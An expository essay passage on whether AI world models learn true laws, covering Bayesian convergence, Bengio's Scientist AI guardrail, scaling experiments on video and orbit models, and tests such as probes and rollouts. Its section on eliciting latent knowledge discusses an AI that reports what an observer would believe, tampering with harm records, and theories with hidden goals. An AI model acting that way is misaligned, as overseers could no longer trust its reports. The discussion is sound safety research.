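Solomonoff published a convergence theorem in 1978. The learner's probability for any sequence of observations is an average over its hypotheses, weighted by their priors. If the true hypothesis has prior w > 0, the learner therefore gives every sequence at least w times its true probability, so the log of the ratio of the true probability to the learner's never exceeds ln(1/w). Summing the expected KL divergence between the true next-step probabilities and the learner's over all steps gives the expected value of this log ratio. The sum is therefore at most ln(1/w) however long the sequence runs, so the expected divergence per step must shrink toward zero.

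Suppose the truth takes 100 bits to describe, which gives it a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The learner's total expected error, measured by KL divergence, is then at most about 69 nats. For yes-or-no forecasts, this limits the expected number that miss the true probability by ten percentage points or more to about 3,500, however much data the learner sees. The bound doesn't fix when those errors occur, so some could come late, after a change in conditions.

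The proof depends only on the learner's overall forecast, whichever hypothesis makes it accurate. In the factory, the direct-cause hypothesis gives the right probability for every passive reading, so the learner's total prediction error is zero from the first day, even if the hidden sensor is real and has a posterior of 0.1%.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a broader result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If a learner gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, its forecasts for the whole future, not only the next observation, converge to the true ones as evidence accumulates. The forecasts of any two learners that meet this condition therefore converge to each other.

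But the theorem covers only future data from the same process that generated the past data. If nobody ever switches a light by hand, it guarantees nothing about what would happen if somebody did. The theorem's condition also fails when the learner's hypotheses leave out the truth, as they did for the fair coin. A learner that considers only 25% and 75% as the chance of heads never converges on the right forecast.

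### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing safe AI on an approximation of this idealised learner. The proposed system, called "Scientist AI", would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate causal theories and weigh them by their posterior probabilities. A neural network called the inference machine would estimate the probability of any answer to any question by averaging over the theories. The system could be used as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of harm is too high.

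They claim that the system's answers would converge to the correct probabilities as computing power grows. The training objective has a single best solution, and the network can train on as many synthetic examples as its developers can generate. The "correct" probabilities here are the posterior given the data collected so far. More computing power brings the network closer to that posterior, but it doesn't bring the posterior closer to the truth. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior, and they explicitly accept that the posterior can be mistaken when the hypotheses, the data or the prior are poor.

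The 2025 proposal and the 2026 paper both guard against misspecification by using a very large class of hypotheses. The 2025 proposal sets no limit on the length of a theory and relies on the prior to penalise long ones. The 2026 paper requires the class to contain at least one correct causal model of the world. The justification is that natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. A class that wide would include the parabola and the fair coin, so an ideal learner would avoid the failures above.

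But a real network has to find theories before it can weigh them. The 2025 paper compares this to a person with poor sight and an altimeter trying to find every mountain on a map. Bengio and colleagues would include all existing scientific theories among the candidates, though they note this doesn't guarantee that the network will discover better ones. So far, researchers have tested the proposed methods only on short theories in particular domains. A theory the network never generates effectively has a prior of zero, so if that theory is true, the system is misspecified.

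Limited computing power also affects which theories the system favours. Bengio and colleagues expect that for large molecules it would favour the approximations of chemistry over the equations of quantum physics, because it would not have enough computing power to work out what the quantum equations predict. This is sensible for prediction, but it makes a theory's weight depend on how much computation the theory needs as well as on how well it fits the data.

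The 2026 paper adds two assumptions about the data. The same mechanisms must govern past and future events, which excludes laws that change on some future date. The data must also be informative, meaning that as they grow, they come to contain everything about the causal model that anyone could ever learn from observable variables. Endless readings from the two factory lights alone would fail this test if anyone could observe the sensor.

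Even informative data can't distinguish between models that agree about everything observable. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example, in which one model treats a mass in kilograms as the cause of the mass in pounds and another does the reverse. The ambiguity matters more for people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs. Bengio and colleagues class these as unobservable and say that in general a system can at best estimate their probability. They point out that the posterior is still well defined, so the system could work out whether the probability of a bad intention, given the data, is above or below 1%. But that probability may depend as much on the prior as on the evidence.

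### Harm that occurred and harm on record

Many safety questions concern latent variables, such as whether a report is true or whether an action really hurt someone. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center named the problem of getting honest answers to such questions "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the AI might know. People train the AI to answer "Is the diamond there?" using cases where they are sure of the answer. The resulting network might report whether the diamond is there, or it might report what a person watching the screen would believe. These two networks would give the same answers in every case that people can check correctly, so the training data can't distinguish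 them.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in Bayesian terms. Under one hypothesis, the one people intended, a variable in the data records whether harm occurred. Under another, it records whether someone registered harm. While the recording works, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so their relative odds stay at the prior value. When the recording fails, the data favor the second. Suppose someone is hurt but the record shows no harm, and that this record had a probability of 1% under the first hypothesis and 99% under the second. That event multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 99. More data can therefore push the learner away from the intended interpretation.

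Their guardrail does not have to choose between the two. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept hypothesis gives too high a probability of harm. If α is small enough, both meanings of harm will almost certainly stay in the set until the first recording failure. If tampering with the records itself counts as harm, the AI could avoid the first act of tampering.

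α is hard to choose. If the intended meaning starts at odds of 1,024 to 1 against, α has to be below about 0.1% for the guardrail to keep that meaning. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions, where too large a reward set off an explosion and ended the game. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and with α near 1, explosions were frequent. The true hypothesis was always on the list in this game, but that isn't guaranteed for a real guardrail.

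Scientist AI's inference machine would average over theories instead of taking the most cautious one. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that this is already safer than ordinary training, which can settle arbitrarily on one of several theories that fit equally well. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, equal priors give a 50% chance of harm, and the guardrail would block the action. But if the theory that predicts harm takes ten more bits to describe, its lower prior reduces the estimated chance of harm to about 0.1%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action.

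The proposers' main answer to ELK is to separate what people say from what is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that develops the idea, distinguishes factual statements, such as a verified temperature measurement, from communication acts, which record only that someone made a claim. The system treats the truth of the claim as a latent variable that may help explain why the person made it. For example, it would treat a claim on a flat-earth website as evidence about what its author wrote, and judge the shape of the earth separately. The 2026 paper sets requirements for sorting statements this way but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

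In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains why he would use natural language for latent variables. A model usually needs examples of a variable before people can ask it about that variable, and nobody can supply examples of a latent one. If latent and observed variables are both expressed in natural language, people can ask about the latent ones in words the model learned from the observed ones.

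However, a variable labelled "the diamond is in the vault" could still track the picture on the screen instead of the diamond itself. Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect compression to prevent this, because one fact can explain many records at once, including measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictory claims from different people. A variable with a distorted meaning would explain fewer of them or need a longer description. The 2025 paper uses similar reasoning against theories with hidden goals, since ten extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024.

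This argument is good when many independent records bear on the same fact. If the vault also had a scale under the diamond, a variable that followed only the camera would mispredict the scale's reading. The argument is weakest when every record would fail together, and these are the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues. They also point out that simplicity could favour the wrong answer, because predicting what a person would believe might take a shorter description than translating an AI's complicated model of the world into human terms. Bengio and colleagues assume the favourable outcome and suggest ways to test that assumption, such as checking whether a system gives the same probability to a claim and to its translation.

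They acknowledge that ELK is not fully resolved, because a network could hold knowledge that it never expresses in statements. Their safety argument relies on dangerous predictors being rare. To cause a serious disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the proposed training rewards this. Their bound on risk is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data are informative enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

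## Whether more data, more varied data or built-in constraints remove the shortcuts

Developers of real networks can address each thing that might mislead an ideal Bayesian learner. They can collect more data of the same kind, collect data from more varied conditions, or build in constraints that exclude some explanations. Several groups have tried these remedies in small worlds whose rules they wrote themselves, so they could check what each remedy changed.

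### More data for the orbit network

The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues had a poor internal map of space, with an R² of 0.86. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a good map appears.

They used a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line as a sine wave. They divided the line into V bins, trained a small transformer on D tokens to predict the next bin, and measured the map's error as 1 − R². For 64 to 1,024 bins and roughly 6,000 to 100,000 tokens, the error closely followed this formula:

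1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data cuts the error by 55%, and doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2.5. A developer who doubles the bins to get finer predictions therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map's error the same.

The formula, in which error falls as data grows, did not hold in larger tests. With 7,000 bins, as in the orbit network, the gains slowed markedly as the data grew towards 100 million tokens, although the map was still improving. For the orbit network's 20 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about one in ten million, but the actual error was 0.14. Orbits are not sine waves, so the comparison is rough, but the formula's figure is too low by a factor of more than a million.

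Wider embeddings, meaning longer lists of numbers for each bin, did not help either beyond about eight numbers per bin. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 numbers to 768 helped little and may have made the map worse. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more, but coarser bins also make predictions coarser, so the best number of bins is a compromise that depends on the amount of data.

### Video models inside and outside the training range

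Researchers also disagree about whether video generators learn physical principles or reproduce patterns from their vast training data. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) tests the models by having them continue videos of events such as a falling chain of dominoes. However, outsiders can't easily tell which scenes are new to a large commercial generator.

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training video models from scratch on clips from a two-dimensional simulator. In the clips, balls moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell along a parabola. A model received the first three frames of a clip and generated the rest. The researchers then compared the balls' velocities in the generated clip with the true ones.

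Increasing the number of training clips from 30,000 to 3 million and the size of the model from 22 million to 310 million parameters reduced the error from 0.022 to 0.012 for balls moving at constant speeds within the training range. The same measurement on the true clips gives 0.010, so scaling up removed about five-sixths of the error that a model could remove.

*Can a Video Generation Model "Understand" the Laws of Physics*, the Doubao (Seed) Team's summary of its own work, reports that scale did not help at speeds outside the training range. The error there was about ten times higher than at speeds within the range, and an even larger model did no better. The law being tested, that a ball keeps its velocity when nothing touches it, is one of the simplest in physics.

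Kang and colleagues found that the models imitated the training clips that most resembled the new one. After training on speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, a model shown a slower ball tended to speed it up. If the training set also contained mirrored clips, in which balls moved the other way, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the frames the model had been given. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. Resemblance seemed to depend most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape.

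Missing information about the initial state does not seem to cause the errors outside the range. These errors grew slightly when the researchers also supplied the initial state as numbers, and grew much more when they supplied it as text.

The models did much better between training examples than outside their range. In the collision tests, the researchers removed square regions from the training range of the two balls' starting velocities. Errors inside these gaps stayed close to those on familiar velocities, even when a gap was large, but errors outside the whole training region were large. With a single ball, a narrow gap in the training speeds did little harm, but a wide gap hurt accuracy.

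So a data set that surrounds every case of interest might be enough, whether or not the model has the law. Surrounding the cases gets harder as the number of variables grows. One variable has two extremes, but ten variables that can each be low or high have 1,024 combinations of extremes, and the data would need all of them to surround the full range.

### Hidden faces and a misleading loss

The balls in those clips were in plain view, but *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube filmed by a fixed camera that shows only three of its six faces. The model receives a picture of the solved cube and a list of nine turns, and generates a video of the turns. Stickers leave the picture and come back elsewhere, so the model gets the colours right only if it accounts for how the turns changed the hidden faces.

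The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million clips. The clips covered less than 0.02% of the roughly 46 billion possible sequences of nine turns. The test sequences were all new, so a model could not succeed by memorising whole sequences.

The table covers one frame after each turn and gives the share of these frames in which all 12 visible stickers had the right colour. A petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations per second.

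| Model | Training compute (petaflop-days) | Frames fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | about 0.1 | 44.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | about 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 550 million parameters | 1.33 | 67.1% |
| 1 billion parameters | 3.14 | 83.7% |

The largest model started far behind but finished ahead. Adding clips alone helped less. A 120-million-parameter model improved only from 48.1% to 49.3% when its training set grew from 5 million to 8 million clips. These results are good evidence that larger networks can learn to track something they don't see. It is less clear that they learn the rules of the cube in general, because every test had the same starting position and number of turns as the training clips.

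Prediction loss, the usual measure of progress, was also misleading. After 1.5 million clips, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss on held-out clips than the 70-million-parameter model, but it got 3.7% of frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. This is probably partly because the loss is measured with the true earlier frames as input, while mistakes in a generated video carry over into later frames. The models also learned early to draw a convincing cube, which can lower the loss even when the colours are wrong.

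The video models mainly struggled to keep track of hidden stickers through pixels, not to learn the rules. A network with only 2.8 million parameters that received sticker colours as symbols instead of pixels got the final colours right in 94% to 99.9% of tests after 20 turns, using less than a hundredth of a petaflop-day. Showing all six faces in the video also raised accuracy substantially. Guo and colleagues extrapolate that the video models would need much more computing power to reach 98%, but don't trust the exact figures.

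### More kinds of scene

Kang and colleagues also tested variety separately from the amount of training. They used a simulator in which a red ball falls and collides with four of eight possible objects, such as jars, bars and other balls, giving 70 kinds of scene. They trained their largest model on 6, 30 or 60 of these, kept 10 for testing, and had people judge how many of the generated clips looked physically abnormal.

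| Kinds of scene in training | Abnormal clips, familiar kinds | Abnormal clips, new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

On familiar kinds of scene, the three models looked almost equally good. The model trained on only six kinds scored best on three of the four standard measures of video quality, because it had trained on each example ten times as often. A developer who tested only on familiar scenes would have had no reason to collect more varied data.

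Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on all 60 kinds produced abnormal clips for 24% of the new scenes, compared with 10% for the large model. These scenes combined familiar objects in new ways, so the result supports using more varied data to handle unfamiliar combinations, but not speeds beyond the training range. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover fundamental laws.

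### The number of tasks that makes memorising stop

Variety can also mean the number of different problems a network has to solve. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many problems a transformer must be trained on before it switches from memorizing them to solving them by a general method.

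Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network received up to 16 examples, each with a random list x and the value y = x₁w₁ + … + x₈w₈ plus noise, and had to predict y for a new x. Training used a fixed set of M tasks, with fresh examples every time.

A network can do this by memorising the M training tasks, working out which ones fit the examples best, and averaging their predictions. It can also estimate w directly from the examples by ridge regression, which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Memorising gives the best possible predictions on the training tasks, since it amounts to Bayesian learning with exactly those tasks as hypotheses, but ridge regression is best on new tasks.

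Suppose that w is a single number and that the training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3. The network receives 16 examples from a new task with w = 2.4, in which each x is 1 or −1 and the noise is the same size as in the experiment. The memoriser assigns almost all its probability to w = 3, the closest training task, while ridge regression typically gives about 2.36.

Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memoriser, and that networks trained on more tasks moved towards ridge regression. Giving the networks more examples without adding tasks strengthened whichever method the variety of the data already favoured. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks (2¹⁴), the extra examples eventually made the network more like the memoriser and worse on new tasks. With more than about 33,000 (2¹⁵), they made it more like ridge regression and better on new tasks.

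Above the threshold, the networks learned the general method even though the memoriser would have predicted the training tasks better. The best-fitting model was therefore the shortcut, not the model with the true structure as in the theorems about recovery, and the networks avoided it because training did not reach the best fit.

The compression account of Kasetty and colleagues explains part of this. A list of 33,000 tasks takes a long description, while ridge regression takes the same short one however many tasks there are. But by that account, memorising the tasks should win out given enough extra data, because its better predictions on the training tasks would eventually outweigh its longer description. Instead, the networks moved toward ridge regression, even when the researchers trained small ones for four times as long. How training searches for a solution must therefore be part of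 the explanation.

Larger networks needed as much variety as small ones, or more. A small network switched methods at 2,000 to 4,000 tasks and a larger one at 16,000 to 33,000, presumably because the larger one had more room to memorise. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but reduced accuracy somewhat.

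The results for more complicated tasks are more encouraging for the optimists. Each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only roughly doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length. The network therefore didn't need to see anything close to every task. It is harder to judge whether language works the same way because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear what counts as one task in a large collection of text or how many tasks the collection contains.

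### The range of actions tried

Data can cover many situations and still leave out most of what an agent could have done in them. For example, a driving log might contain braking from every speed, but if the drivers always brake equally hard in the same situation, a model can't use the log to separate the effect of the brakes from that of the situation. Zhang and colleagues show that separating these effects depends on how much the actions vary within the same state.

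In their setting, the action is partly a fixed response to the state s and partly random:

a = √(1 − σ²) Ks + σ × noise

Because K is a rotation, the overall spread of the actions is the same for every σ, and only the share that the state doesn't determine changes. When σ = 0, the agent follows a fixed rule, so the effect of its actions is not identifiable. When σ is larger, the effect is identifiable, but what the model learns about it can be fragile. If a model's avoidable error on the agent's usual actions is δ, its error on freely varied actions can reach δ/σ² or more. With σ = 0.2, δ/σ² is 25 times the avoidable error in training.

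Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with such an error exists, but not that training will find it. To test this, they trained networks on 100,000 transitions in a two-dimensional world, with four different observation functions. At σ = 0, the networks accurately predicted the results of the usual actions but made large errors on other actions. These errors shrank as σ rose. The networks recovered the state well at every σ, so the errors came from failing to learn the effects of actions.

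The errors also harmed planning. A planner used the model to predict where each of 210 action sequences would end, then chose the one predicted to end nearest a goal. The chosen sequence often ended far from where the model predicted when the training actions varied little, but the planner almost always reached the goal when they varied a lot.

More data can reduce δ, so in principle enough data can compensate for any σ above zero. But at σ = 0.2, a model would need a training error 25 times smaller to get the same guarantee as at σ = 1. This matters for robots that learn from skilled demonstrators, who tend to act similarly in similar situations. Such data can also make the state harder to recover, as goal-directed motion did for the Reacher arm. The proofs assume linear dynamics and observations that reveal the full state, and neither assumption holds for most real robots.

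### A short memory that leads to forces

Liu and colleagues also tried constraints on the orbit network. They simulated planets that each orbit one fixed sun, and gave the transformer exact coordinates instead of bins so that it did not have to learn a map of space. At first, small errors fed into later predictions, and the generated planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for such errors. With the best noise level, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the networks with bins at every amount of data.

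The model still had no precise representation of the force. With 100 past positions as context, a linear probe could recover the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force only with an R² of about 0.9. When the context was cut to two positions, the R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because of how acceleration enters the motion. Over a short time step Δt,

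next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1 and moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Without the sun's pull, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). With the pull, it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.04 closer to the sun in the first coordinate. This shift is the inward acceleration, 1, times the square of the time step. A network that receives only two positions has to make this correction at every point, so it has to represent something equivalent to the pull. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

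However, the network with the long context predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. A developer choosing by predictive fit would have picked this curve-fitting network. Liu and colleagues suggest that the force-based network should cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation.

The constraint also builds in some physics, and a constraint like this removes a shortcut only when it suits the world being modelled. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's law determines the next position from the current one and the one before. In their data, every sun pulled equally strongly. If the suns had different masses, two positions would give the planet's place and speed but not the strength of the pull, and the network would need a longer context. A short context would also be wrong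 for a cube with hidden faces if the model had to rely on earlier frames to know what was behind it.

### Supplying the state or the rules

Telling the network the hidden state during training is a stronger constraint. Guo and colleagues had their 20-million-parameter model predict the colours of all 24 stickers and use them to guide the video. With the same 3 million clips, the share of correct frames rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. The 550-million-parameter model without this constraint reached about the same accuracy but used thirty times the computing power.

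The improvement is much larger than any from a similar increase in data alone. But the training needs the true colour of every sticker, including the hidden ones, and only a simulator can provide that. For ordinary video, nobody has a complete list of the hidden variables, let alone their values. The researchers acknowledge that their handmade list of stickers may not carry over to other worlds.

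In *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), people specify the rules as well. A program tracks the state and applies the rules, and a frozen video model draws the result. The test has 50 pairs of cases. Each pair shares the same first image and action, but the two cases have different hidden states and therefore different correct outcomes. A model that received only the image and the action could not get both cases in a pair right, however large it was. The program solves this problem, but this is not evidence that a network can discover rules, because people supplied them.

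*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video generators capture patterns that go along with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether training on passive video can ever be enough without interaction, interventions or built-in physics.

### Environments with unstated rules

The optimists' best behavioural evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments with unstated rules. An agent must try actions and watch what changes to work out how each environment behaves and what counts as success. Leading AI systems' scores rose sharply during 2026.

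If the environments are new to a system, imitating the nearest training example should not get it far, since two environments can look alike and follow different rules. The system also chooses its own actions, so it can pick an experiment for which the possible rules predict different results, just as releasing the object at radius 2 distinguished the two force laws. A high score is therefore better evidence that the system learned the rules than accurate prediction of recorded data is.

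A high score for completing set goals doesn't show that an agent has learned all the rules of its environment. The agent can succeed with only the rules that bear on its goals, much as the Othello networks often recovered only enough of the board to find the legal moves. For example, an agent that learns that touching a key opens a door can finish the level without learning what happens when the key hits a wall. Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees a full model of the environment only for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals in it, and a score on set goals doesn't establish that an agent can do so.

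We also can't tell from the rise in scores which remedy worked, because newer systems may differ from older ones in size, training data and training methods all at once. They may also rely on software around the network that stores notes or runs programs. If that software keeps track of the state of the game, part of the improvement comes from a constraint that people built in, not from anything the network learned by growing larger.

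## Tests that could settle the question for AI world models

ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the dispute, because each of the rival positions could explain a rise in its scores. A decisive test is one where those positions predict different results. For physical laws, Yuan and Liu have worked out exactly when such a test exists and what resources it requires.

### When experiments can identify a law

Yuan and Liu consider a learner with a set of candidate laws, a set of possible sensors and a list of experiments it may run. They prove that the learner can recover the true law to any accuracy, given enough trials, if and only if every two different laws in the set predict different average readings in at least one permitted experiment. This must hold whichever sensors go with the two laws. The set of laws can be infinite, but it must be compact, which roughly means that a finite selection from it can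 approximate every member as closely as we like.

If no permitted experiment can distinguish two laws, the learner minimizes its worst-case error by predicting their average. The accelerations under the two orbit laws have a mean squared difference of 1.24, so predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 1.24/4, or 0.31, whichever law is true. No learner that can observe only circular orbits can guarantee a smaller error.

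If every pair of candidates can be told apart by some experiment, a finite list of experiments is enough for any chosen accuracy. The learner repeats them, averages the readings and returns the candidate whose predicted readings are closest to those averages. However, Yuan and Liu count only the data the learner must collect, and searching through the candidates could take an impractical amount of computation.

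The condition on sensors matters even when prediction is perfect. In one of their examples, a system responds to pushes with an unknown strength, and a sensor multiplies the true state by an unknown factor. The readings depend only on the product of the strength and the factor, so a learner can predict every reading exactly while the squared error in its estimate of the law stays at 0.0076, however many trials it runs. After the learner takes 1,024 readings of an object whose true state it knows, the error falls to about 0.0000025.

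Identifying a law can also be expensive. Yuan and Liu compare two instruments for a learner that assumes only that the law is bounded and changes at a limited rate from state to state. One instrument records the state, with noise, some time after a release. The other measures directly how fast the state is changing at a chosen point, which they call observing the field. If the learner wants an average squared error of ε and the system has d state and action coordinates, the necessary budget grows in proportion to

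ε^(−(d+4)/2) for state readings, and ε^(−(d+2)/2) for direct field observations.

To halve its typical error, the learner has to sample the states twice as finely along each of the d coordinates, which means 2^d times as many places. With field observations, it also needs four times as many readings at each place to halve the noise. With state readings, it has to estimate the rate of change by dividing a small movement by a short time. It must halve that time as well, which doubles the effect of the noise, so it needs sixteen times as many readings at each place. With one coordinate, halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many field observations or 32 times as many state readings. With four coordinates, it takes 64 times as many field observations or 256 times as many state readings.

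These are worst-case requirements for a learner that knows almost nothing about the form of the law. A network could manage with far less data, but only if its inductive bias happened to suit the world.

### Choosing the release

Choosing between two known laws is much cheaper. In the release from radius 2, the predicted distances differ by 0.138 and each reading has a random error of 0.1, so the average of n readings has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n. The best test picks the law whose prediction is closer to the average, so it goes wrong when the error of the average exceeds half the gap, 0.069, in the wrong direction. The probability of this is

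Φ(−0.69√n)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. It falls from about 25% for one release to 8% for four and 2% for nine, and twelve releases are enough to bring it below 1%.

The starting point and the time of the reading matter more than most increases in the number of trials. The table gives the number of releases needed for an error rate of at most 1%.

| Released from rest at radius | Time of reading | Gap between the predictions | Releases needed |
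|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

Both laws predict the same reading 0.6 time units after a release from radius 1.03. A second reading halfway through separates them in principle, but reaching 1% then takes 22,772 releases. In a test of an AI system, a right and a wrong model can also give answers so similar that only an enormous number of trials would tell them apart.

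### What a pass and a fail show

Suppose a network has been trained on videos of orbits. Researchers could test in several ways whether it has learned inverse-square attraction, and the results would support different conclusions.

A probe that accurately reads position and velocity shows that the representation contains them, at least in situations like those the probe was trained on, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned the correct force law. A failed probe is weak evidence that a quantity is absent, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't extract. Probing for the force itself is more informative, provided the test includes radii at which the laws differ. *NewtPhys* (2026) provides realistic rendered videos labelled with the forces, collisions and deformations at every pixel, which researchers can use to probe large vision models for these quantities.

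Editing a network's internal representation can show whether the network uses a variable. We could change the representation so that it encodes an object at rest at radius 2, then check whether the predicted object initially accelerates inward at 1/4 or 2. A successful edit would be good evidence about both the variable and the law. A failed edit would be ambiguous, since it may have missed part of the representation or produced a pattern of activity that never occurs naturally.

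The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests how well a network transfers from a few examples. This shows whether the network uses the state when it learns something new, but a network that fails may still represent the state.

A rollout feeds the model's predictions back in as input for many steps. This is a harder test than one-step prediction because errors accumulate. An error that grows by 10% a step is about 17 times larger after 30 steps. A good rollout shows that errors stay small along the tested paths, though a model of circular orbits could pass forever with the wrong law. In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum, even a model with the exact law would soon drift from the truth if its estimate of the starting state were slightly wrong.

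Predictions after an unseen intervention test the dynamics most directly. If the network correctly predicts releases from many radii that it never trained on, it has either the law or something that gives the same answers over that range. If it fails, its dynamics are wrong there, provided that the input contained everything needed for the right answer. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) describes a benchmark that shows why this condition matters. Each of its 2,832 altered scenes changes one object, and the researchers simulate every altered scene again to find the true outcome. Some changes are visible, such as deleting, moving or resizing the object. Others affect only its mass and leave the first image identical, so a model given only that image could not tell the original scene from the altered one.

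*The Flip Test* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical scenes on either side of a sharp boundary, such as one where a ball just clears a wall and one where it just hits the wall. A model that always predicts that the ball clears the wall is right in half of the scenes but never in both scenes of a pair. The test also includes matched controls and closely spaced variations to check that the predicted outcome changes at the true boundary and nowhere else. Eleven video models rarely passed even the test's first level, on either real or simulated scenes.

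A world model should also keep unrelated things the same when one thing changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, finds recent benchmarks moving towards a common procedure. Researchers fix the initial state, change one action or physical parameter, and check that the right outcome changes and the rest of the scene does not. If only gravity changes, for instance, a ball should follow a new path, but the camera and background should stay still. Researchers also record which constraint the model breaks first and when.

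### High reward with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied rollouts, probes and task reward to the same models, so their study shows how often the tests disagree. In a faithful model, predicting from an encoded state has to match encoding the real outcome. If r(s) is the representation of state s, f the true dynamics and f̂ the learned dynamics, this means that for every state s and action a,

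f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Suppose the state is an object's position on a line, an action of 1 moves the object one unit, and the encoder doubles every position. If the object moves from position 1 to position 2, its representation changes from 2 to 4, so the learned dynamics must add 2 for this action. If they add only 1, they give 3, and the model is unfaithful even though its encoder is perfect.

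Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute latent rollout consistency by applying the learned dynamics repeatedly to the encoded start of an episode, using the recorded actions, and comparing the result with the encoding of what actually happened. The score is an R² across episodes, so it is zero for a model that predicts only as well as the average representation and negative for one that does worse. Representations could be easy to predict because they are nearly the same for every state, so the researchers also train probes to check that the representations still encode the state.

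They first damaged a planner that used the true simulator of the cart and pole, to see how each measure responded. When they added noise to the dynamics, reward and consistency fell, but probes still read the state perfectly. When they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, consistency could collapse while probe accuracy and reward stayed high. A low consistency score therefore proves that a model is unfaithful, but the model may still earn high reward.

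Of the three trained models, DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, while TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWM does neither and relies on a separate planner after training. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole on a moving cart, and reach a target with a two-jointed arm. The researchers trained four copies of each model for each task and type of input, and tested them on 1,000 episodes of varied random actions.

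The table gives results for the cart and pole. Consistency is measured after ten predicted steps, and velocity error is expressed as a percentage of the error of a control probe with shuffled targets.

| Model | Consistency, true state as input | Consistency, images as input | Velocity error, true state as input | Velocity error, images as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
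| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks from images even when their rollouts were poor after a few steps. LeWM's short rollouts from images were good, but it earned a reward of only 151 because swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps. It earned 757 when it received the true state.

Velocity was the weakest part of the representations. Across the three tasks, probes recovered positions with errors of 0% to 7% in most conditions, and velocities with errors of 3% to 22%. The models have to infer velocity from several images, and when TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one frame, their velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than the control. Supplying the true initial velocities along with three frames raised TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but did not help DreamerV3. Missing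 velocities therefore explain only part of the problem, and the earlier experiments with scrambled states suggest that the rest comes partly from the difficulty of undoing the observation function.

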